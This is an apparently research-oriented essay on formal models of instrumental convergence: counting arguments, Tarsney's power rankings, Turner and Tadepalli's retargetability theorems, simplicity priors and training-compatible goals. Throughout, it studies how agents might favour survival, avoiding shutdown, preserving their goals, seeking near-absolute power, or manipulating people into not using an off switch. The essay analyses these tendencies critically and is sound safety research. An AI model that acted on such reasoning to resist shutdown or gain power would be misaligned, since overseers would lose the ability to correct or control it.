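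In the example with the faulty screen, each certain plan is as likely to beat a coin toss as to lose to it. But with normally distributed utilities, each certain plan has a 28% chance of being the best of the four, and each coin toss 22%. Switching off is therefore optimal 56% of the time, slightly less often than with uniform utilities. Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 12.5% when there are four.

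Gallow doubts that a preference for certainty supports the usual list of convergent goals. An agent that improves its own thinking may find its later choices harder to predict, and a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by surviving than by ceasing to exist.

#### More choices later

Another bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a series of prizes, and each day she can take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she must take the last one if she reaches it, only one of her ten plans takes the first prize, so she waits on the first day with probability 9/10. This is the familiar count of histories when outcomes are certain. It favors waiting because taking a prize ends the game, so the branches have different lengths.

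The argument changes slightly depending on how Sia plans. A resolute chooser picks a complete plan at the start and follows it, even if a later step no longer looks best when she reaches it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what her future self will do and takes that as given. In the prize game, a sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the others, so she is also likely to wait.

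Having more choices later can make Sia more likely to take a risk now. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If there is only one round, she is equally likely to choose either. If she would get the same choice once more after surviving, and her desires are sampled normally, the probability that she plays at least once rises to 64%. Additional rounds raise this probability further because each adds plans that begin with playing roulette.

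This bias can conflict with the preference for certainty. In the comments on his draft, Gallow considered plans that begin by seeking power. There may be more of them, which counts in their favor, but they may also be less predictable, which counts against them. He did not know which bias would win in a realistic case. The faulty screen gives an answer for one small case. Suppose switching off still leaves two certain histories, but an agent that stays on has more buttons, each followed by its own coin toss between two screens. With independent uniform utilities, switching off is optimal with these probabilities:

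| Buttons while on | Probability that off is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 48% |

So the agent needs twice as many uncertain plans as certain ones before staying on becomes the likelier choice.

A commenter on the draft objected that comparing single plans misses the point of instrumental convergence, since any two plans might be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all the best plans begin with "improve technology". The objection is correct, as the pixel example with utility over observation histories shows. Any one surviving history has an even chance of beating the death history, but there are 10¹⁹⁶ surviving histories, so the best history is very likely to be one of them.

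The commenter's own example is less convincing. In it, an agent makes a million edits to a list of a thousand numbers. Improving its technology lets it change a number by 0.1 at a time instead of 0.01, but doesn't change the number of available actions. If every sequence of edits produces a different path, and the utilities of different paths are independent, larger edits give no advantage, because the agent has equally many paths with or without the improvement. Larger edits help only if similar paths have similar utilities. The commenter did suggest a distribution of that kind, but also said that any other high-entropy distribution would do.

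#### Keeping the same desires

Gallow finds support for only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires. Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, she has a reason to keep her desires if she prefers b, and no reason either way if she prefers a. If she also cares about whether her desires change, she has three worlds to compare: keeping them and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the utilities of these worlds are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, because each world is equally likely to be the best and two of the three involve keeping them.

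This argument matters for utility over AOHs because it works even if every branch has the same number of buttons. The proof that the tendency vanishes assumes that the agent can carry out whichever sequence of actions it likes best. But if its first action replaces its utility function, its later self will carry out the sequence that the new function ranks highest. That action therefore leaves only one possible history, while keeping the original goals leaves kᵀ⁻¹. With ten buttons and 50 steps, 10⁴⁹ variants favor keeping the original goals for each one that favors the change, provided the agent can predict what it would do afterwards and can't bind its later self to the original plan.

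Gallow concludes that the three biases he identifies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. One of his reasons is that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

### Rankings of power and their gaps

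In the faulty-screen example, the better choice changed from one orbit to another. Tarsney shows that no general measure of power can avoid this. His proofs use a "random agent", which maximizes expected utility and whose utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric between outcomes, gives some probability to every region, however small, of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to functions that value all outcomes equally.

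He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence for a ranking of situations. A ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent facing two options is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Such a distribution can approximate a random draw from any single orbit, so if a ranking is weakly convergent, at least as many members of each orbit favor the higher-ranked option as favor the lower-ranked one.

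Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, including those it gets by randomizing between plans. He offers four ways one set can give more power than another.

| Relation | What it requires | Strongest grade of convergence in Tarsney's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | B contains all of A and something more | Strict |
| Interiority | A lies inside B, with room to shift probabilities in every direction | Absolute |
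| Permuted inclusion | B contains a relabeled version of A and something more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabeled version of A lies inside B, with room in every direction | Strict |

Tarsney uses inclusion to argue for survival. A dead agent has one lottery left, and a living agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. He also argues that free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Both arguments assume that the outcome doesn't record how the agent got there. An AOH does record this, so it differs between a living agent that does nothing and a dead one, and between an agent that ignores what it sees and one that never looked.

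When utility is defined over complete AOHs, only permuted inclusion can rank two first actions. The histories that begin with "on" and those that begin with "off" don't overlap, which rules out plain inclusion. Both versions of interiority require that the agent be able to shift probability toward every outcome, but an agent that has stayed on can't give any probability to a history that begins with "off".

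The two permuted relations need a correction because Tarsney allows any relabeling of outcomes. Consider a lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Moving each probability along by one place gives a second lottery with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Suppose the agent values only one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values. The agent prefers the first lottery if it values the first outcome, and the second lottery if it values either of the others. It therefore prefers the second lottery two times out of three, but Tarsney's proposition implies that the agent is equally likely to prefer either lottery, since each is a relabeling of the other. The problem disappears if the relabeling only swaps outcomes in pairs, as Turner and Tadepalli require.

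#### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Tarsney proves that no weakly convergent ranking can compare every pair of situations, and many remain unranked. The proof uses two positions that give an agent different kinds of control over six outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face an even lottery over the other five. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/8, leaving 1/8 for each of the rest.

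An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the others worth 1, gets 1 from the first position and 7/8 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the others worth 0, gets 1/5 from the first and 3/8 from the second. Both descriptions treat the outcomes symmetrically, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which position a random agent will choose.

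The faulty screen has the same structure. The agent that values only one history does better by staying on, because that leaves more histories it might like, while the agent that values two or three prefers the certainty of switching off.

Being unranked by permuted inclusion is almost the same as neither option set containing a copy of the other. The two differ because Tarsney's agents can randomize. If staying on offered only one coin toss between two histories, an agent that switched off could match those probabilities by tossing a coin between its own two histories, so switching off would rank higher. With two buttons, staying on involves four histories and switching off only two. An agent that switched off can't reproduce both coin tosses by randomizing, and an agent that stayed on can't turn a coin toss into a certainty, so the options remain unranked.

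Unranked options can still differ greatly in how many variants favor them. In the colored lights example, none of the four relations ranks pixel 1 against pixel 2, yet almost no variants favor death. Tarsney acknowledges that relations weaker than his can also be strictly convergent.

#### Absolute and near-absolute power

An agent has absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney notes that every agent that maximizes expected utility weakly prefers having absolute power to any other situation. He adds that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so instrumental convergence should predict more about agents that have a good chance of getting it.

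Suppose there are ten possible final states. An agent in control gets the state it chooses 99% of the time, and otherwise gets one of the other nine at random. By randomizing its choice, it can produce any lottery that gives every state a probability of at least 1/900. If the alternative to control is a lottery that gives every state a probability above 1/900, that lottery lies inside the set the agent could produce with control, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all the states will prefer control.

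If the alternative to control is one particular state for certain, the two options are unranked. An agent that dislikes only one of the ten states will usually prefer the certain state, although control is worse by only 1/900 of the difference between the best and worst states. Near-absolute power therefore restores the ranking when the alternative is uncertain, but when the alternative is certain, it only limits how much the agent could lose by taking control.

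Tarsney expects these results to be less useful in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute control, and where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. He adds that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are described finely enough. When utility is defined over complete AOHs, absolute power is impossible if the agent has more than one possible first action, because taking one action rules out every history that begins with another.

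## Which utility functions are counted

The counts so far treat every permuted variant of a utility function as a goal an agent might have. In the Pac-Man example with death, a cherry and an apple, two of the six variants rank death above both fruits, although hardly anyone would want such a goal. Turner took up this problem in 2022, pointing out that people usually reward agents for features they can observe, such as eating dots or scoring a touchdown. If we shuffle a reward like this among the states, the result usually follows no simple rule, so nobody is likely to specify it.

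A plausible set is a restricted set of utility functions that a designer or training process might actually produce. If we count only the functions in a plausible set D, what matters is the part of each orbit that lies inside D:

orbit of u within D = {φ·u : φ is a permutation of the outcomes and φ·u is in D}.

Turner and Tadepalli prove their result in this more general form. As in the scaling law, n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ must turn each A-favoring function into n B-favoring ones, with no overlaps. They must also satisfy a closure condition:

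if u is in D and favors A, then φᵢ·u is also in D, for every i.

When this holds, at least n times as many functions favor B as favor A in every orbit within D. The condition is weaker than requiring D to contain every variant of its members. A B-favoring function may have variants outside D, because the argument only uses variants of functions that favor A. Adding B-favoring functions to D therefore can't break the condition, but each A-favoring function we add needs n variants in D.

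The Pac-Man example is small enough to check by hand. The table shows what happens when we keep only some of the six ways of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0.

| Functions we keep | Number | Favor death | Favor survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Those that rank the cherry above the apple | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Those that don't rank death last | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Those that rank death last | 2 | 0 | 2 |
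| Those that rank death first | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, one of the functions gives 10 to death, 0 to the cherry and 5 to the apple. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes death the worst outcome, which takes the function out of the set. The closure condition therefore fails for this swap, and the ratio falls from 2:1 to 1:1. In the fourth row, no function favors death, so the condition holds trivially. A restriction can strengthen the tendency to survive, remove it or reverse it.

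### Utility functions that ignore actions

Turner used the closure condition to explain why survival is favored by most utility functions over observation histories (OHs) but not by most over action-observation histories (AOHs). We get the functions over OHs by restricting D to the functions over AOHs that ignore actions.

In the two-step example with the dark screen, suppose that a function in D gives 0.9 to (dark, dark), 0.2 to (dark, L) and 0.6 to (dark, R). To show that functions over AOHs split equally, we used a permutation that swaps "off" with "on" and keeps the later button press. Here is its effect on this function:

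| AOH | Utility before the swap | Utility after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| off, dark, left, dark | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| off, dark, right, dark | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| on, dark, left, L | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| on, dark, right, R | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The swap turns a function that favors switching off into one that favors staying on. But the new function gives different utilities to the first two histories, even though the agent sees the same thing in both. It depends on which disconnected button the agent presses, so it isn't in D, and we can no longer use this permutation to show that the two sides are equal.

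The imbalance comes from the permutations that remain, not from losing the proof of a balance. One of them swaps (dark, dark) and (dark, L) in every AOH, including the impossible ones, and leaves the actions unchanged. It turns any function that ignores actions into another that does too. If the original favored switching off, the new one favors staying on and pressing left. A similar permutation swaps (dark, dark) and (dark, R). Together they satisfy the closure condition with n = 2, which gives the familiar share of two thirds.

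A commenter was puzzled by Turner's claim that the tendency to keep options open basically disappears for utility functions over action-observation histories, because many of these functions ignore actions and should still favor survival. The commenter wondered whether some subtle property of infinite sets explained this.

One finite orbit is enough to answer this. Take a function over OHs that gives a different utility to each of the nine possible sequences of two observations. There are 36 AOHs, and each of the nine utilities appears four times among them. The number of variants is

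36!/(4!)⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁹,

and only 9! = 362,880 of them ignore actions. Of these, 241,920 favor staying on and 120,960 favor switching off. The whole orbit splits equally, so among the variants that depend on actions, switching off must be ahead by exactly 120,960. That lead is a tiny fraction of 10²⁹, but it's enough to cancel the tendency among the functions that ignore actions.

The commenter also asked whether just adding observations of actions to a realistic utility function could prevent power-seeking. This wouldn't help if utility still depended on the same things, just as installing an action logger doesn't change any agent's incentives.

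### Goals built from features

Designers often define a reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + … + αₖfₖ(s),

where f₁(s), …, fₖ(s) describe the state s, and the weights α₁, …, αₖ determine how much each feature is worth. The natural variants of such a reward reassign the weights to different features, so they always have the same form. With a few weights in place of a separate number for every state, the tendency can become stronger or weaker.

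In one of Turner's examples, an agent goes left or right and then settles in a cell, where it receives the same reward forever. On the left, it can settle in a triangle cell or a blank cell. On the right, it can settle in a circle cell, a star cell or a blank cell. If every cell can have its own reward, going right offers three outcomes and going left offers two, so the guaranteed share for going right is only 1/2.

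Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape. Both blank cells are then worth 0, whatever the weights. Swapping the triangle with the circle turns the options on the left into {circle, blank}, and swapping it with the star turns them into {star, blank}. The agent can get both sets by going right, so the right side contains two copies of the left, and the guaranteed share rises to 2/3. The two copies share the blank cell, which Turner and Tadepalli deliberately allow in their definition.

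If the three weights differ and at least one is positive, the exact share is also 2/3, because each shape is best in a third of the variants. If all the weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank cell and doesn't care which side it is on.

In another example, the features are the agent's coordinates, so R = αₓx + αᵧy. Suppose going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right makes (1, 0) reachable, possibly along with other cells. Whenever going up is strictly better, swapping the two weights makes going right strictly better, so at least half of the variants weakly favor going right.

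This argument fails if the two sides' coordinates have opposite signs. Suppose that the agent can settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1) by going left, and at (1, 0) or (1, 1) by going right. Swapping x with y can't turn the left outcomes into the right ones, because it doesn't change any signs. Going left is better if both weights are −1, and going right is better if both are 1. Swapping equal weights changes nothing, so each of these pairs of weights is the only member of its orbit, and neither direction wins in every orbit.

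We can still say something about the average. The best cell on the right is worth αₓ + max(0, αᵧ), and the best on the left is worth −αₓ + max(0, −αᵧ). The difference is

2αₓ + αᵧ.

Reversing the signs of both weights therefore reverses the agent's choice. If each pair of weights is as likely as its negation, the agent is equally likely to make either choice. The orbit count doesn't include this symmetry because changing signs is not a permutation.

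Turner gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping them. Shapes meet this condition, since swapping the triangle cell and the circle cell has the same effect as swapping their labels. The condition fails for opposite coordinates such as (−1, 0) and (1, 0), because a reflection turns the first into the second and no exchange of x and y does that.

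Features can also omit almost everything that staying alive makes possible. Suppose the only two features are whether the agent is dead and whether it is alive. There are then only two weights, and if they differ, half of the variants favor death. With a separate reward for every state in the same environment, variants that favor survival might outnumber those that favor death by 1,000 to 1 or more.

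#### Rewards for resources

When the features are resources, the signs of the weights can matter more than how we permute them. Turner and Tadepalli consider a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* in which each item the player holds at the end adds a fixed weight to the reward. The first room has a key, and a nearby room has a sword. They argue that if the agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave. But they also list holding both items as a possible result of leaving. If both weights are positive, holding both items is worth more than holding only the key, so an optimal agent should leave however the weights are permuted.

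Turner made a similar point about the strategy game *StarCraft II*, using a reward that gives a weight to each resource the agent has at the end of a game against a fixed opponent. If any weight is positive, he expects the agent to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. If all the weights are negative, the agent should get rid of everything it has, and afterwards it doesn't matter whether it loses. Reassigning the weights among the resources can't make a negative weight positive, so the outcome depends on which sets of weights are plausible.

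Even negative weights don't always make an agent harmless. A commenter suggested that an agent that started with many resources might have to cripple its opponent before it could dispose of them without interference. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games but not in the standard one, where a player starts with few resources and can quickly spend them.

Turner thinks the ways people specify goals are flexible enough for the closure condition to hold in the appropriate situations. The examples make this believable for rewards that can put high weight on any of several resources, but they don't establish it for a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown. Such a designer might produce many functions that favor shutdown and none of the variants that favor survival.

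### The structure of ordinary reward functions

In an earlier exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to strong instrumental convergence. But he shared Ngo's intuition that this might not be true of utility functions sampled uniformly over universe-histories, which describe everything that ever happens. He listed three kinds of structure that reward functions usually have and arbitrary functions over universe-histories lack:

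- They are additive over the steps of a run.
- They are based on observations, either directly or through a model of the world that the agent builds from what it observes.
- They are agent-centric, because they depend on what the agent can observe from its own position in the world.

Turner's explanation is that these rewards let the agent earn points repeatedly. For example, it might find an input that scores highly and keep showing itself that input. The method works at many times and in many situations, and an agent that stays safe can use it for longer. A utility function over exact universe-histories needn't reward any repeatable activity, since it can assign a higher value to one sequence of events than to another that is almost identical.

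This is a plausible mechanism, but Turner did not prove that the three properties are sufficient. Additivity can even favor death. If a living agent loses 1 point per step and a dead agent's score stays the same, the agent should die as soon as possible. Additive rewards favor survival more than arbitrary functions over AOHs do, but in the pixel example they favor it exponentially less than arbitrary functions over OHs do.

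Rewards based on observations can also produce behavior of little use. Turner imagined trying to get a robot to clean a warehouse by rewarding it for what its camera shows. The robot would probably find a wall that happened to score highly and keep looking at it. It would have a reason to protect its camera and its view of the wall, but not to collect resources it doesn't need for that.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

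We could give more weight to simple goals instead of deciding one by one which goals are plausible. A simplicity prior gives a utility function u a weight of about 2^−K(u), where K(u) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes u. Each extra bit halves the weight. The simplest function gives every outcome the same utility, so it doesn't favor any of them.

A commenter asked Turner whether his results would still hold under a prior like this. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. He argued that for any function that favors A, we can find N variants that favor B. A program for each variant only has to compute the original function and then apply a permutation. If the permutation always adds about the same small number of bits, each variant has only slightly less weight than the original, and the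 N variants together have far more.

The objection was that a program also has to specify which of the N variants it computes. This takes about log₂ N bits, so each variant has only 1/N of the original's weight. Their combined weight, relative to the original, is

N × 2^(−log₂ N) = 1.

The number of variants therefore gives B no advantage. Shah accepted this correction but still expected B to be at worst slightly less likely than A.

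The second step also doesn't add a constant number of bits, as the argument had assumed. To find suitable permutations, the program needs a description of the environment, which gets longer as the environment gets more complicated. Even a very simple environment could take well over 100 bits to describe. At exactly 100 bits, the argument guarantees the B-favoring variants only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of the original's weight. The objector claimed only that Shah's argument fails to rule out B-favoring functions being this improbable, not that they are. Shah then retracted his claim, although he still thought similar results were likely in practice.

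Turner had to correct a theorem of his own for the same reason. It gives a lower bound of the form

(weight of functions favoring B) ≥ 2^(−c) × (weight of functions favoring A).

Turner had originally claimed that one value of c would work for every environment. After the correction, c depends on the environment, so the guarantee gets weaker as the environment gets more complex. He suggested that combining many permutations might improve the bound, since they surely can't all be complicated.

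This could help only to a limited extent, because only a few of the d! permutations of a set of d outcomes can have short descriptions. By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^−K(φ) of all the permutations add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. So even if we combine every permutation, this method can't show that the functions favoring B have more total weight than those favoring A. To show that, one would have to find B-favoring functions that are simple in their own right, such as one that gives 1 whenever the last screen shows R.

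#### Simple goals about actions

Turner argued that, for utility over action-observation histories, a simplicity prior would change the numbers but not the general conclusion that the tendency to keep options open disappears. A short program can assign 1 to every history in which the agent takes a certain action at a certain step, and 0 to the rest. Such a program can be written for any action and any step, so simple functions can favor any sequence of actions.

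Some simple functions of this kind are closer to what a designer might want. In one example Turner discussed, the utility is 0 if the agent ever disables its off switch, and otherwise a positive score for the final state. He called this approach hacky because it rules out the bad action directly. It also leaves the agent free to manipulate people into not using the switch.

In the exchange about action loggers, Givoli replied that very few of the functions that depend on the action record are simple. If the agent makes n choices between two actions, there are 2ⁿ possible records, and specifying an arbitrary function that assigns 0 or 1 to each record takes about 2ⁿ bits. For 50 choices, that is about 10¹⁵ bits. He added that the record is no more special than any other small part of the environment.

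The number of bits doesn't settle the question, because an arbitrary function of almost anything is complicated. We need to know what proportion of the simple functions depend on actions. Givoli's other point is more relevant, because many simple goals in a rich environment have nothing to do with the record. But neither he nor Turner estimated the proportion.

A rough calculation shows why it matters. In the pixel example, suppose that a fraction w of the total weight belongs to functions that ignore actions, and that nearly all of these favor starting with pixel 2 over starting with pixel 1, which kills the agent. If the remaining functions split equally, the share that favors pixel 2 is about

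w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2.

This is 55% if w is 10%, and 95% if w is 90%. Turner's expectations, neither of them proved, seem to have differed between discussions. He told Ngo that power-seeking functions might have most of the weight under a simplicity prior, even among functions over universe-histories, but he later expected such a prior to make no qualitative difference for AOHs.

The calculation also assumes that simple utility functions over OHs favor survival as strongly as arbitrary ones do, but some very simple ones don't. Suppose the utility of an OH is the number of steps at which the image stays the same. A living agent has to flip a pixel at every step, so the utility is 0. If it flips pixel 1 first and dies, the image stays the same for the remaining 49 steps. Only about one variant in 10¹⁹⁶ favors pixel 1 over pixel 2, and this function is one of them.

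## Agents that do not maximize, and what can be said of trained systems

Nearly all the counts so far assume an agent that always finds its best option. In the pixel example, this would mean comparing almost 10²⁰⁰ histories, which no machine could do one at a time. In his exchange with Turner, Ngo argued that it is a mistake to think about optimal policies at all, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and finding it would take unlimited computation. He suggested that the optimal arrangement of human neurons for leaving descendants would probably include enormous amounts of knowledge at birth, but that this doesn't help us predict what people do. He also said that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in *StarCraft* but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program that plays it.

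Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. But those proofs cover methods that store a separate value for every state, and he conceded that nobody uses such methods for hard problems. His better reply was that we can sometimes rule out some behavior without predicting what an agent will do. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, a capable agent should see it too.

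This is reasonable when the better options are easy to find. Suppose an agent has independent random utilities over observation histories (OHs), and it considers only the death history and nine surviving histories. It still prefers survival with probability 9/10, but the odds in favor of survival have fallen from 10¹⁹⁶:1 to 9:1 because the agent can't choose a history it never considers.

Turner later wrote that he had been wrong to disagree with Ngo. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about the utility functions an agent uses in its own planning, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

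### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the counting argument works for any decision procedure whose choices we can redirect by changing a parameter, even if the procedure isn't optimal. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses something in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter might be a utility function, the reward function used in training, or any other setting we can permute.

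A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one permutation φ reverses every preference for A:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

In every orbit, at least as many members then favor B as favor A. This version assumes that every permuted variant is an allowed setting.

The stronger version allows a restricted set Θ of settings and uses n permutations. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit within Θ, we can choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every setting θ that favors A:

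- Each permutation makes the procedure favor B, so f(A | φᵢ·θ) < f(B | φᵢ·θ).
- Each new setting φᵢ·θ is still in Θ (the closure condition).
- Different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points. So φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j and θ′ is also in the orbit and favors A.

Then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A in every orbit within Θ, by the same argument as for the scaling law.

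The term "retargetable" covers some procedures that nobody could redirect. A Pac-Man agent that always chooses death is not retargetable, because no parameter setting changes its choice. But an agent that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random does count as retargetable from death to survival. It survives two thirds of the time whatever the setting, so no setting favors death and the conditions hold trivially.

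### Six ways of choosing

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the scaling law holds for several procedures besides maximizing expected utility:

- A minimizer picks the option with the lowest expected utility.
- A Boltzmann agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is its expected utility and the temperature T controls how erratic the agent is.
- A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.
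- A best-of-k agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
- A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best tenth.

As before, B has to contain n copies of A, and each involution has to map the full option set onto itself.

The table shows the probability that an agent using each procedure chooses death in the Pac-Man example, where death, the cherry and the apple have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each column of probabilities covers two of the six variants.

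| Procedure | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Variants favoring death | Variants favoring survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 4 |
| Minimizing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | 4 |
| Boltzmann, T = 5 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2 | 4 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Best of two draws | 56% | 33% | 11% | 2 | 4 |
| Quantilizing, top half | 67% | 33% | 0% | 2 | 4 |

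The satisficer is equally likely to die or survive in the four variants missing from the last two columns. A more random Boltzmann agent, with T = 20, chooses death with a probability of at most 42% in each of the six variants, so all of them favor survival.

A more general theorem covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. It applies even to irrational rules, such as picking the option whose utility is closest to 4. An agent following this rule chooses death in the two variants where death is worth 5 and survival in the other four.

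The average probability of death in every row is 1/3, the same as for an agent that picks an outcome at random. The procedures differ greatly in how well they serve the agent's goal, but the average is the same because the outcomes are symmetric. Agents in this example therefore tend to survive even without intelligence or any interest in survival.

The results for histories also hold for these procedures. If the agent in the pixel example minimizes or satisfices, the ratio in favor of pixel 2 is still at least 10¹⁹⁶ to 1 with utility over observation histories (OHs) and 1 to 1 with utility over action-observation histories (AOHs).

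However, the theorem covers only agents that choose among outcomes, and an agent might instead choose among sequences of actions. Turner and Tadepalli mention this in a footnote, comparing it to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A maximizer gets the same utility either way, but a satisficer may behave differently if many action sequences lead to the same outcome.

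In the two-step screen example, two button sequences (off then left, and off then right) lead to the dark OH, while one leads to each of L and R. Suppose the three OHs have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer accepts any OH with utility at least 3.

| Utility of the dark history | Chance of "off" if the agent picks an acceptable OH | Chance of "off" if it picks an acceptable button sequence |
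|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the satisficer picks among OHs, no variant favors switching off. If it picks among button sequences, four of the six do. The utility function is the same, but the idle presses after switching off now count in favor of switching off, as they did with utility over AOHs. So for agents that don't maximize, defining utility over observations isn't enough to guarantee a tendency to stay on. The agent must also treat two plans that lead to the same observations as one option.

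### Which choices the parameter can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* to show that it matters what we can retarget. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose only "down" keeps the player alive at the first step, and the agent maximizes an arbitrary reward for its first action. If "down" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with any other action's makes a fatal action optimal. There are four such swaps, so the procedure is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the fatal actions, and so at least 4/5 of the variants in every orbit weakly favor dying.

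The same bound holds for a simple learning algorithm that doesn't know the rewards in advance. On each trial, it usually takes whichever first action has had the best results so far, but sometimes picks one at random. After these trials, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this algorithm is also four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other actions.

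By contrast, most reward functions over the screen at step 1,000 favor leaving the first room, as mentioned earlier. If S screens are possible without leaving and L screens require leaving, the procedure is n-fold retargetable from staying to leaving, with

n = ⌊L/S⌋.

If 200 screens don't require leaving and 1,000,000 do, n is 5,000. A player who dies at the first step can't reach those screens, so most of these reward functions also favor "down". The same first move is therefore fatal for most variants in only one of the two cases.

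Arbitrary utility over AOHs resembles the case with rewards for first actions. If the record includes a dead player's button presses and all the utilities differ, each first action is favored by an equal share of the variants, so 4/5 of the variants favor a fatal move. Utility over OHs resembles the case with rewards for later screens, because a dead player's button presses no longer affect what appears on the screen.

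Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions, instead of final outcomes, among the situations where their results aren't worrying or don't apply. They write that it "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful". The lower usefulness matters for anyone hoping to make agents safe by giving them goals about actions. We usually want an agent to achieve a result without having to tell it which actions to take, and the theorem applies to agents that we can redirect toward many different results.

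### Training that never finds the other rooms

A reward function can make leaving the room optimal without producing an agent that leaves. DQN, an algorithm that became well known in 2015 for learning to play Atari games, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. With the item rewards from Turner and Tadepalli's earlier example, no choice of reward weights gets DQN out, so permuting them can't retarget it to leave. If an agent never reaches the other rooms during training, the rewards there can't affect what it learns.

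Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, records the places it has discovered and how to return to them. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable because it can explore well enough to find many more combinations of items, though they did not measure this. They also speculate that algorithms generally become more retargetable as they become more impressive.

A small model shows how exploration could produce the tendency. Suppose that a Pac-Man agent always discovers death during training but discovers each fruit only with probability p, independently of the other. It then chooses the best outcome it has discovered. With utilities 10, 5 and 0, the probability that it chooses death is

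- 1 if death is worth 10,
- 1 − p if death is worth 5, because it dies unless it has found the better fruit,
- (1 − p)² if death is worth 0, because it dies only if it has found neither fruit.

If p is below about 0.29, all six variants favor death. Between 0.29 and 0.5, two favor survival and four death. Above 0.5, four favor survival, as they do for an optimal agent. So an agent can show the full tendency without exploring perfectly, but the tendency reverses if the agent isn't competent enough.

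Better exploration may not be enough if training has other biases. The theorem requires permutations that redirect every setting that favors A, and these may not exist if some kinds of behavior are much easier to learn than others. Ngo also raised the possibility that neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to plan for consequences, in which case they could do well on almost any reward function without developing the usual instrumental goals.

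Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that agents were not yet dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. This is less reassuring now that agents are far more capable. Their prediction that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce power-seeking agents also assumes that different rewards would give agents different internal goals, which they describe as speculation.

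### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, bring training into the theorem more directly. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function over states. This function can differ from the one the designers used, but it must make the agent's behavior optimal in every state the agent visited during training. The set of all such reward functions is called the training-compatible goal set.

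They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behavior was consistent with either of two goals, getting the coin or reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent reaches a new state where one action shuts it down. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it can't return to any state it visited in training. We can then permute the rewards of the states it can still reach without changing how well the goal fits the training data, so the permuted goals stay in the set of goals that fit.

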